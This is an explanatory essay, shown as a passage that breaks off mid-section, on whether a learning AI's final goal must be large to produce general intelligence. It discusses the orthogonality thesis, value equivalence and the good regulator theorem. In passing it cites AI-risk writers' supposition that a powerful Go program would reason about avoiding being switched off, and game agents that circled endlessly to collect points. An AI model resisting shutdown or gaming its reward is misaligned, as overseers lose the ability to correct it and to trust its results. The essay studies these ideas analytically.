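# Must a learning AI's final goal be large enough to require general intelligence, and what happens if the goal changes?

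## Final goals, intelligence and how a learning system gets both

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term when asking what a very capable machine would do, since two equally skilled machines with different final goals could act quite differently. They mostly discuss finished agents, whose skill they take for granted. A machine that learns is a harder case because its goal can both select its actions and supply the signal from which it learns. If one goal does both, a machine with a small goal might never learn much, and a machine that became broadly intelligent might have done so because its goal was large. The goal could also change partway through learning, after it had already shaped what the machine knows.

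An imaginary robot that delivers parcels in a town will serve to define the basic terms. Its final goal is that parcels reach the right doors. It also keeps its battery charged, but only because a flat battery stops deliveries. Charging is therefore an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. The remaining terms describe how the robot acts and learns:

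- A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Example: "at the fountain, with a parcel for Mill Street, turn left".
- A world model is information in an agent that makes it possible to predict how actions will affect the environment. A street map is one, since it shows that a left turn at the fountain leads to the bridge.
- A reward is a number that scores what the agent has just brought about, such as one point for each parcel delivered.
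- A loss is a number that measures error, so that lower is better. The robot's loss might be the squared gap between the journey time it predicted and the time the journey took.
- Gradient descent is a method of learning that changes a system's internal numbers (its parameters) in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Suppose the robot allows 3 minutes per block, predicts 30 minutes for ten blocks, and arrives after 20. The loss is 10² = 100. One small step might lower the allowance to 2.8 minutes, and the loss on the same trip would fall to 64.

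### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of goals and intelligence usually start with a claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent of nearly any degree of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be very good at this and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island, because a search for good plans can serve any goal.

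Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, presents a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would then have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither question is especially hard. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake would face only the same two questions, so it should be able to plan at least as well as the people who make them for money.

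The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom points out that it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them.

He also adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complex goal. The goal takes up memory, and for it to really be the agent's own, it may have to be built into the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may also not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong included both exceptions in his version of the thesis, which covers only goals of feasible complexity that do not intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence.

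The exception for weak minds implies that a complex goal needs a capable mind, but it does not imply the converse. The converse is closer to the size requirement, the claim that a learner becomes generally intelligent only if its final goal is large enough to need general intelligence.

How much the orthogonality thesis rules out depends on its scope. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) separates a strong reading, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong reading. The Arbital entry uses the same two terms differently. Its weak form is that an agent with the goal exists somewhere among all possible designs, and its strong form adds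 that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. Both usages concern which agents can exist. The entry states explicitly that the thesis does not cover every architecture or every way of constructing agents. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can be set up to care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. So Bostrom's thesis could still be true even if some training method produced general intelligence only under certain goals, because there might be other ways to build an intelligent agent.

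The orthogonality thesis also doesn't show which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. Bostrom grants in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible but hard to build, and he thinks simple goals would be easier to give a machine than human-like ones, which is already a practical link between goals and design. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers wrongly infer that intelligence and goals are unrelated from the claim that combinations of them are possible. In its author's informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are far too small to measure how common the confusion is, but the objection is sound, because showing that a combination is possible gives almost no information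 about how often it will occur.

### Skill at a goal, and breadth

"Intelligence" is also ambiguous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard argument that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people in virtually every domain, endangers humanity. The first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the first needs general intelligence of the human sort, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

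Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. An AI dangerous enough to worry about would need the general's ability to reconsider its task, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also reconsider its final goal. Their example is an imaginary, hugely improved Go program. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

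In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a paperclip maximiser could certainly consider preserving ecosystems instead, but that being able to think about a proposition doesn't mean being led to accept it. The machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips, by which switching nearly always loses. He concludes that all intelligence, including reflection on goals, can count as instrumental. Dung argues similarly in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them. Häggström concedes that most of his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He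 also admits that his defence is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

Häggström seems right on the narrow point that reflecting on goals does not require a second, goal-free kind of intelligence, at least if that reservation does not apply. But being skilled at one thing is still different from being able to learn many. The computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but could not play checkers. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Deep Blue with AlphaGo, whose underlying methods also worked for chess and Atari games. On that account, generality is a matter of degree, and should be judged more by how much a system can learn than by how much it already knows. The page concedes that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

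General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve new problems across many different domains. It is compatible with Häggström's view, since solving each of those problems could serve a single final goal. The difficulty is explaining where a learning system gets this breadth, which depends on how the system is built.

### Two ways to build an agent

In one design, the world model, the goal and the procedure for choosing actions are separate parts. The delivery robot would then work like this:

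1. It observes where it is and what it is carrying.
2. It lists some possible plans.
3. The world model predicts what each plan would lead to.
4. The goal assigns a score to each predicted outcome.
5. The robot carries out the plan with the best expected score.

In symbols, it chooses the plan $a$ that maximises $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, where $P(o \mid a)$ is the world model's probability that plan $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the goal's score for that outcome. The goal appears only in $U$. Suppose the world model predicts that the northern route delivers ten parcels over five kilometres and the southern route eight parcels over two. A robot whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible goes north. If the goal changes to travelling as little as possible while delivering at least eight parcels, the same robot goes south, with every prediction unchanged. The world model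 can learn from its own prediction errors, whatever the goal is. The separation is not quite perfect in practice, because the goal influences where the robot drives and so which streets it sees.

The other design has no separate component for a goal. The robot starts with a policy whose parameters are more or less arbitrary, tries things, and collects reward. A learning procedure then changes the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A standard update is gradient ascent, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. After many rounds the robot delivers parcels well, though it may never have compared two plans.

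In that second design, the reward ranks outcomes and also affects what the robot stores, because only the reward changes $\theta$. If the library's opening hours make no difference to deliveries, training does not favour parameters that record them. But the hours may matter indirectly, since readers leaving at closing time might block the road, and then training puts some pressure on the parameters to record them. Changing the goal is also harder in this design, because the old policy stays in place until further training changes it, and the robot must learn anything the new goal requires that it never stored.

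The page on general intelligence gives an example. Alice, new in town, memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but she will struggle to get anywhere else. Beth can use the map to plan a route to any place, though the planning takes longer. Engineers often choose Alice's approach because planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, but it relies on networks that learned to estimate the chances of winning at Go, and those estimates would be of little use for a different goal.

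Dung sees some support for orthogonality in systems that learn from reward. He argues that training can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, provided that certain conditions hold, such as rewards not being too rare. Some video-game agents have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collected points. These cases show that a pointless reward can produce real skill, but the skill is narrow. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If not, complex abilities would somewhat limit which rewards a system could have learned from, and therefore which goals it could have.

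Language models do not fit neatly into either design. They first learn to predict human-written text, and developers then usually train them further on reward. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He also argues more broadly that values help an intelligence focus on what is relevant, and that one without them would run into the frame problem, with more possible outcomes to evaluate than any physical computer could manage. The argument about text describes how one kind of system comes about, so it does not refute Bostrom's claim about possible agents. The frame problem is a more serious objection, since it would count against the planner with separate parts. But people who made paperclips for money would face just as many outcomes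 and would cope by ignoring most of them. Heylighen could answer that they cope only because they have human values. Whether he is right depends on how much of a sense of relevance comes from values and how much from knowing what causes what, which his argument does not settle.

For systems that learn, it also helps to divide the everyday word "goal" into two terms. The training objective is the reward or loss that a learning process uses to adjust a system. The learned goal is the goal, if any, that the resulting system itself pursues. The robot's training objective might be one point each time a doorstep sensor registers a parcel. The robot might then learn to pursue getting parcels to the right doors, or producing signals from the sensor, or it might have nothing worth calling a goal. Dung, who uses "goal" loosely for a pattern in behaviour, takes the reward function to determine the system's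 final goal. However, the training objective and the learned goal can differ, as researchers have observed in some trained agents.

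## The argument that a learner's goal must be large

The case for the size requirement treats the training objective and the learned goal as one thing. Its usual subject is a machine with a single final goal, which learns from its own progress towards that goal. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A learner's final goal supplies its learning signal, meaning the reward or loss that changes it.
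2. The learner acquires only the abilities that this signal rewards.
3. A narrow goal rewards only narrow abilities.
4. Therefore, a learner that became generally intelligent had a large goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If a learner has become generally intelligent, its signal rewarded general ability (premise 2), and that signal came from its final goal (premise 1), so the goal was not narrow (premise 3). The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions, that the learner got its abilities from this learning rather than from its designers or a copy of another system, and that its goal stayed the same. If the goal changed, the conclusion applies only to the goal the learner had while it was learning.

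The main objections attack different steps:

- Against premise 1: a system can learn from its prediction errors and act on a goal that comes from somewhere else.
- Against premise 2: training can leave a system with abilities that never earned it anything. People design cars and play chess, though no distant ancestor gained by doing either.
- Against premise 3: a goal that is simple to state may be so hard to achieve that it rewards broad ability.
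- Against the assumption of a fixed goal: developers may replace a goal, or it may drift.

Theorems about what an agent must know in order to do well bear on premises 2 and 3.

There is also a small gap between the premises, which concern what a signal rewards, and the size requirement, which concerns goals that need general intelligence. Suppose the delivery robot gets 95 parcels in 100 to the right door by memorised routes, and would get 97 there if it understood the town and its people. We wouldn't say that delivering parcels needs such understanding, since 95 may be enough, but the signal still rewards it for the two extra parcels. A defender of the requirement should therefore take "large enough to need general intelligence" to mean that broad ability raises the score by enough to affect learning, not that the goal cannot be achieved without it.

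### A paperclip maximiser and the concept "dog"

*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong by a writer using the name meanderingmoose, is probably the fullest statement of the argument. The author marks it as low confidence and suspects that it misses something about how to put goals into intelligent systems. The post starts from Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole universe into them. Bostrom used the story to argue that people must be careful about which final goal they give a machine. The post asks whether people could give a generally intelligent machine a final goal in the first place.

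The answer depends on which of two types of system turns out to be generally intelligent:

- Type 1 systems have one final goal at their centre. They learn by gradient descent towards settings that achieve it better, as AlphaGo did with winning at Go.
- Type 2 systems have no task at their centre. They learn by making their world model match their inputs more closely, much as a baby comes to understand objects and words without any overall task to guide it.

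For type 1, the author describes training as a walk downhill. The landscape has an axis for every adjustable number in AlphaGo, so each point is a possible setting of those numbers, and settings at lower points play Go better. Nobody can see the whole landscape, but the training process can find which way is down by simulating games at one point, then take a small step that way. According to the author, this works for Go because there is a fairly direct path down and because nearly everything in the environment matters to the goal, since any stone on the board can affect who wins.

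Neither condition seems to hold for a machine that learns to maximise paperclips in the natural world. There are so many ways to get more paperclips that the landscape would be jagged, with no feasible path to its lowest point. Most of what the machine observes would also be only indirectly connected to its goal. Dogs, for example, have almost nothing to do with paperclips, so the machine would never form the concept "dog". The author concludes that general intelligence is unlikely to come from type 1 systems, though someone might yet find a way.

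The two difficulties are separate. On a jagged landscape, training might fail to find the concept "dog" even if the concept would be useful. Better training methods or intermediate rewards could help with that. The second difficulty is that the concept would be too weakly relevant to the goal, adding too little to paperclip output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory run's output varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1000$ paperclips, and that having the concept "dog" adds an average of $\delta = 0.1$. A trainer comparing runs with and without the concept would need about $n = 2\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 200$ million runs of each before the difference was even as large as its own standard error. Gradient descent doesn't test concepts one at a time like this, but it has to detect the same faint signal in the same noise. So a paperclip maximiser might never acquire the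 concept, even if it would be slightly useful. This is a weaker claim than saying that the goal gives no reason to learn about dogs, and it depends on how much data and computation the learner has.

The post presents type 2 systems as the likelier route to general intelligence instead of looking for a larger goal. In effect, it keeps premises 2 and 3 for systems built around a task and drops premise 1 for the rest. Its example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that learned by predicting the next word in a text. GPT-3 could write stories and poems and do some arithmetic, though badly, because text contains all of these.

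The author argues that developers of such a system give up control over it. Suppose they want GPT-3 always to portray humans favourably. They cannot specify this before training, when the system has no concept of a human, and they cannot insert it afterwards, because nobody understands how its 175 billion parameters work together. They can only apply "pressures", such as a filter on the output, which, somewhat like hunger in people, are usually but not always effective.

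This contrast is flawed because GPT-3 has a landscape too. It learned by gradient descent on next-word prediction, a training objective like any other, just as a type 1 system would learn by gradient descent on its goal. The difference is what the objective is about. A defender of the size requirement could then argue that GPT-3 supports their view, because predicting all kinds of text is a very large goal.

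Lecture slides from McGill University on the idea that reward might be enough to produce intelligence raise the possibility that the world is too complex to model in full without goals to focus the learner. This argument against learning a world model without a goal is close to Heylighen's point about relevance. Learning from text avoids some of this difficulty because people have already selected what to write down.

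### What a reward-trained system leaves out

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge approaches premise 2 by considering how much computation flexible goals require. A planner with separate parts can switch goals easily but takes a lot of computation to run, so engineers usually give up some of that flexibility. They give up more when they train the entire system from its reward, as in the original deep Q-learning work, in which networks learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Millidge argues that any world model such a system has covers only information relevant to its own reward, and that nobody can recover other information from it later.

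A system that was ready for any goal would have to store facts that its present goal never uses and give up shortcuts that work for only one task. Millidge connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A system can become very good at a few things with fairly modest resources, but the resources needed to be good at everything are prohibitive.

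This supports premise 2, at least for systems that learn from reward alone, but the word "only" makes the premise stronger than Millidge's claim. He places systems along a curve from full flexibility to full specialisation, with both humans and powerful deep learning systems somewhere between. He thinks the important open question is how much performance a system gives up for each gain in flexibility.

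Readers objected that none of this bears on the orthogonality thesis, which is about what agents can exist. Millidge had distinguished between designing an intelligent agent for any goal and having one agent switch between arbitrary goals while running. He meant only to deny that such switching is easy. When a reader complained that the distinction was in a footnote, he moved it into the main text.

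One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* agrees that goals shape knowledge. If two radically superhuman agents had the same computing power but different goals, one would almost certainly know more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers. But both agents are superhuman, and either could presumably learn the other's subject. If general intelligence is the ability to learn across many domains, Millidge's argument could be right about what a learner's world model contains even if general intelligence doesn't require a large goal.

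A stronger form of the same worry applies to a learner that has finished learning. One commenter on LessWrong imagined a version of the board game Othello in which a player can press a "win" button on the first move. A perfectly trained agent would press it and need to know nothing about Othello. Another commenter replied that developers stop training language models well before that point, because continuing would waste computation, so the perfect agent may be a poor guide to real ones. Both points seem right. Rewarding an agent for winning doesn't preserve knowledge that winning doesn't require, but how much of that knowledge a real system loses depends on how long and hard developers train it.

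### Goals as signs

Another critic of Bostrom, also writing on LessWrong, starts from semiotics, the study of signs and symbols. The critic argues that a final goal is a representation inside the agent and gets its meaning only from its relations to the agent's other representations. Some signs stand for things in the world. In a thermostat, for example, the bend of a metal strip stands for heat. Other signs connect signs with signs, like the thermostat's switch, which connects the bend with cooling. The critic proposes that an agent's intelligence depends on how many such levels it can build and hold in memory.

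The main example is an agent that has learned to find yellow cheese in a video-game maze. A simple version represents its goal as little more than a colour and a shape. A superintelligent version in a maze without yellow cheese would understand that the maze is part of a game running on a computer, so its goal would become something like "build a virtual environment in which the yellow cheese exists". The agent's new knowledge would have changed what the goal means to it. The critic infers that very intelligent agents cannot have very simple goals, and that goals and intelligence grow in complexity together.

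The second part of the critique comes closer to premise 2. The critic argues that machines with a consistent utility function, meaning a fixed scoring of outcomes, learn no more than their task requires, so the people who choose the function also choose the domain. Learning about other things takes time away from pursuing the goal. The critic concludes that intelligence itself is the only goal fully compatible with every level of intelligence.

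Several commenters disagreed. One recommended describing both cheese hunters from the outside, so that an observer can say the cleverer agent has a richer conception of the cheese without saying it wants something different. The commenter added that exploration may be an instrumental goal, and that even if all intelligent machines valued exploring for its own sake, their other values could be alien. Another objected that levels of signs are not fixed, since mathematicians can treat real numbers either as basic objects or as relations among rational numbers. The critic replied that these are two different signs with the same name, and that an agent could know one without knowing the other.

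The first commenter's reply is convincing. The superintelligent cheese hunter's plan and picture of the world have grown, but its standard for success is still the same piece of cheese. So the example shows intelligence making the representation of a goal more complex, not that the agent needed a complex goal to become intelligent.

The point about curiosity is more convincing, though "competes with" is too strong as a general rule. Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips makes 1,000 a day and finds an unfamiliar machine. Studying it would mean making 50 fewer paperclips, but would have a one in ten chance of doubling one day's output. The expected gain is 100 paperclips, so the agent should study the machine. But it has no reason to study things whose use it cannot yet estimate, so it may miss many of the discoveries that would have made it more general.

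### Complex goals in simple minds

The claim that a learner's goal must be large differs from its converse, that a complex goal needs a capable mind. Bostrom accepts something like the converse in his exception for weak minds. Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) makes it the main point of *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015). He argues that a simple intelligence can have only simple goals, because it lacks the capacity for others, while a complex intelligence can have simple or complex ones. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* goes further and thinks the orthogonality thesis fails outright, because some goals do not fit into too simple a world model.

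However, Cannon's essay allows a complex mind to have a simple goal, which the size requirement rules out for learners. Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still reject the requirement. Cannon adds that a mind's structure may rule out certain simple goals. Human intelligence is generally more complex than a butterfly's, but people may be unable to have some of the goals that suit a butterfly. That limit depends on how a particular mind is built, not on the goal's size.

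### Five meanings of "large"

So far "large" has had no exact meaning, and the argument's plausibility depends on which one it gets. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer some help, because they rate the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its generality. They list several possible measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest description of a goal, the number of steps in a plan to achieve it, and the number of objectives the agent must balance. For the size requirement, five measures matter:

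- Length of description: how long the shortest program is that could score success. The technical name is Kolmogorov complexity.
- Breadth of domain: how much of the world can affect success.
- Time horizon: how far ahead the results lie that count towards the score.
- Standard of success: how well the agent has to do. "Make one paperclip" and "make as many as physics allows" differ in this and little else.
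- Distinct goals covered: how many different tasks an agent must do well in order to score well.

*Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI* uses something close to the last measure to define general intelligence. By that definition, people are generally intelligent because, given almost any goal, they will often make progress towards it. But the definition concerns the goals an agent can take on after learning, while the size requirement concerns the goal it learned from.

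Here are rough scores for three goals:

| Measure | Win at Go | Maximise paperclips | Predict any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of description | Middle: the rules of the game | Longest: a test for what counts as a paperclip | Shortest: one formula, leaving out the text itself |
| Breadth of domain | Smallest: a board with 361 points | Largest: anything physical that affects production | Middle: whatever people write about |
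| Time horizon | Middle: one game, often 200 moves or more | Longest: no end date | Shortest: the next word |
| Standard of success | Lowest: beat one opponent | Highest: no number is enough | Middle: the best prediction the text allows |
| Distinct goals covered | One | One | Very many, from translation to chess records |

The order of the goals changes from row to row. Predicting text has the shortest description and the shortest horizon, but it covers by far the most tasks. Maximising paperclips comes first on four measures and joint last on the fifth, although writers often use it as an example of a small goal. They may call it small because it takes few words to state, but those words are enough only for someone who already knows what a paperclip is. In theory, changing the programming language changes the length of a goal's shortest description by at most a constant, but for goals this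 short, that constant could be larger than all the differences in the first row. Counting the training text as part of the prediction goal would also move that goal from shortest to longest.

The plausibility of premise 3 depends on which meaning of "narrow" is used. If it means having a short description or a short horizon, the premise looks false, because GPT-3 gained a fairly wide range of abilities from a text-prediction loss that is a single formula, $-\log p(\text{next word} \mid \text{words so far})$. If it means covering few distinct tasks, the premise is much more plausible. But it then comes close to assuming the answer, since its opponents dispute exactly this point, whether one demanding task in a wide domain could produce general ability. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?* conflates two of the meanings in judging that the paperclip maximiser has too broad a domain and too narrow a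 goal. The goal covers an enormous domain and is narrow only in the sense that it lacks variety.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate existing systems separately for goal complexity and generality, on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for both. A Waymo self-driving car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity, with a 4, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort on the way to its destination, but it gets only 2 for generality. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern the goals a system can handle in use rather than its training objective. Still, they give reason to doubt that complex goals and general ability always come together.

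The premise that a learner needs practice at many tasks does not support the conclusion that a generally intelligent machine must have rich or humane values. The goal of predicting text, for example, covers a great many tasks but contains no preference about what happens to anyone. A careless version of the argument could miss this by using "large" to mean first that a goal covers many tasks and later that it includes rich or humane values.

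### What would follow if the argument were sound

A sound version of this argument would limit which combinations of goal and intelligence a learning process can produce, but not which can exist. It would therefore be consistent with the orthogonality thesis as Armstrong defends it in *General purpose intelligence*. A generally intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist even if nobody could produce one by rewarding an untrained network for paperclips. Its builders would need another method, such as writing the goal into a planner whose world model was obtained separately.

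*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes an argument with a similar structure. It accepts that strange combinations of mind and goal are possible, but claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that lead naturally to more intelligence have an advantage. This claim concerns which agents survive, while the size requirement concerns what a single agent learns, so an agent could meet either condition without meeting the other. As one commenter replied, neither claim bears on the orthogonality thesis, which was never about minds produced by training or competition. But developers now train their most capable systems instead of designing them part by part, so a limit on what training can produce would matter a good deal in practice.

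If a learner's goal must be large, a company that trained a system from scratch on a single small task would not accidentally produce a generally intelligent machine devoted to that task. That would offer some reassurance about safety, but much less about a machine that was already generally intelligent. An observer could infer that the machine's goal was large, in whichever sense premise 3 turns out to need, while it was learning. To infer anything about its present goal, the observer would also have to know that the machine acts on the goal it was trained on, and that this goal has not changed since.

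## What theorems show about how much a goal forces an agent to learn

Suppose the delivery robot's town has ten yes/no features, such as whether the bridge is open, whether it is raining and whether the library is busy, and that none of them affects any other. The town then has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. A robot whose goal depends only on the bridge and the rain needs to distinguish four situations: open and dry, open and wet, closed and dry, and closed and wet. It can treat the 256 states within each situation as the same. A robot with a set of goals that together depend on all ten features must distinguish all 1,024 states, because any two states differ in at least one feature that affects at least one of the goals.

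Causal links between features can raise the number of distinctions the robot needs. If a busy library leads the bridge keeper to close the bridge, a robot that plans ahead must track the library too, and it needs eight distinctions instead of four. If school holidays affect how busy the library is, it needs sixteen. A chain of such links through all ten features would bring the number back to 1,024, even though the goal still involves only the bridge and the rain. So an agent with a simple goal may have to learn about its whole environment if enough of that environment affects success.

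Counting states can also exaggerate how much there is to learn. If the robot has two actions, a full table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state contains about 2.1 million independent numbers for ten yes-or-no features. But if the features are independent, each needs only four numbers, which give the chance that it will be "yes" at the next step for each combination of its present value and the robot's action. Two features then need 8 numbers and ten need 40, so the broader set of goals requires the robot to distinguish 256 times as many states but learn only five times as many numbers. The more the features interact, the more numbers the robot has to learn.

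### What a model may leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the first half of this example into a general principle. Their subject is an agent that learns a world model and then uses it to plan. Such an agent usually relies on a value function $v$, which gives each state a number for how much reward the agent can expect from there onwards. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it looks one step ahead:

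$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two world models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and value function in the set. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment is good enough for planning with those policies and functions, even if it is wrong about everything else.

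For example, suppose a robot leaving the depot ends up at the market with probability 0.5, the school with probability 0.3 and the quarry with probability 0.2. If the market and the school are each worth 10 and the quarry is worth 0, the expected value is 8. Any model that gives the quarry a probability of 0.2 gives the correct expected value, even one in which the robot never reaches the school. If there is a second goal, for which the market is worth 10 and the other places are worth 0, the expected value for that goal is 5. A model that is adequate for both goals must therefore give the market 0.5 and the school 0.3, so the two value functions together determine all three probabilities.

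Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of policies and value functions grows, the set of adequate models can only shrink. Once the first set covers every policy and every function, only the true model is left. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) describes the same result, explaining that more models are good enough when there are fewer policies and functions to get right.

How fast the set shrinks depends on how different the value functions are. A third goal that valued the market at 20, the school at 10 and the quarry at 0 would add nothing, because its values are the sum of the values for the other two goals. For a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where the rewards are already known, Grimm and colleagues show that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions leave at most

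$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions of freedom in the model. The freedom disappears when $m = |A|$ and $k = |S|$, so in the ten-feature world 1,024 independent value functions would be enough, together with one independent policy for each action.

A value function that depends only on the bridge and the rain consists of four numbers, so at most four such functions can be independent of each other. A robot with a thousand different goals about the bridge and the rain would therefore have no more reason to learn about the library than a robot with four. Counting distinct goals, which seemed the most promising of the five measures of "large", overstates the size of a set of similar goals. A better measure is the number of independent value functions among the goals.

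The principle gives some support to premise 3 of the argument for the size requirement, that a narrow goal rewards only narrow abilities. It gives much less support to premise 2, that a learner acquires only what its signal rewards, because it describes what an agent doesn't need to know, and an agent may learn more than it needs. The true model of the environment is value equivalent for every set of policies and functions, so an agent with the narrowest possible goal could know everything about its environment and still plan well.

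Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what matters for planning. They prove that the usual way of learning a model, which is to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent has the capacity to represent one. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that under the same capacity limits, models learned for value equivalence can outperform models learned in the usual way. These results give engineers a reason to build agents that ignore irrelevant facts, but they don't imply that every learner will do so.

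### What a memory must keep

An older theorem seems to give the lower limit that value equivalence lacks. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity under control, as a thermostat does with temperature. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but readers still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

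Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper. They count a regulator as successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is lowest when the outcome is most predictable. They show that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, but it could also respond to every state in the same way. For example, a shop that never opens always has no queue, so by this measure it regulates its queue perfectly without any information about its customers.

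John Wentworth, who thinks the 1970 title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper, repairs the result in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. His idea is to put a bottleneck between what the agent observes and what it does. In the ten-feature town, it would work like this:

1. In the evening, the robot observes all ten features.
2. It stores what it needs in a limited memory and loses access to the observations.
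3. In the morning, it receives a task whose success depends on some of the features as they were the evening before.
4. It acts on the task and its memory alone.

If the task always concerns the bridge and the rain, two bits of memory are enough. If the task could concern any pair of features, the robot needs all ten bits, because a smaller memory would have to store two different states in the same way, and some task would depend on the difference. When the observations are unclear, the robot has to store probabilities instead of facts. Wentworth's theorem applies under three conditions: the agent acts optimally, its memory is as small as possible, and the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference in the evidence changes the best action for at least one of them. The memory must then contain exactly what the observations reveal about the system. *A Generalization of the Good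 Regulator Theorem* extends the approach to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

The theorem states precisely how a wide range of tasks can force an agent to keep a model. The agent's memory contains nothing that the tasks don't need, but this follows from the assumption that the memory is as small as possible, so the theorem doesn't prove premise 2. Training doesn't normally search for the smallest memory that would work, so a trained system could keep a good deal more.

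Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, try a different repair. They point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. This result covers very simple agents, but it is a weaker claim. An observer may be able to interpret a thermostat as having beliefs about a room without being able to learn much about the room from the thermostat.

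### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of the stronger kind in *General agents contain world models*, one that also covers imperfect agents. They study goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as an input and act on it. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never change. A world model here is a set of approximately correct values for these probabilities.

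Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth $n$ is the number of subgoals that the agent may have to achieve in order. "Go to the depot, then to Mill Street, then back to the depot" has depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, and its depth is then that of the longest one. The failure rate $\delta$ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

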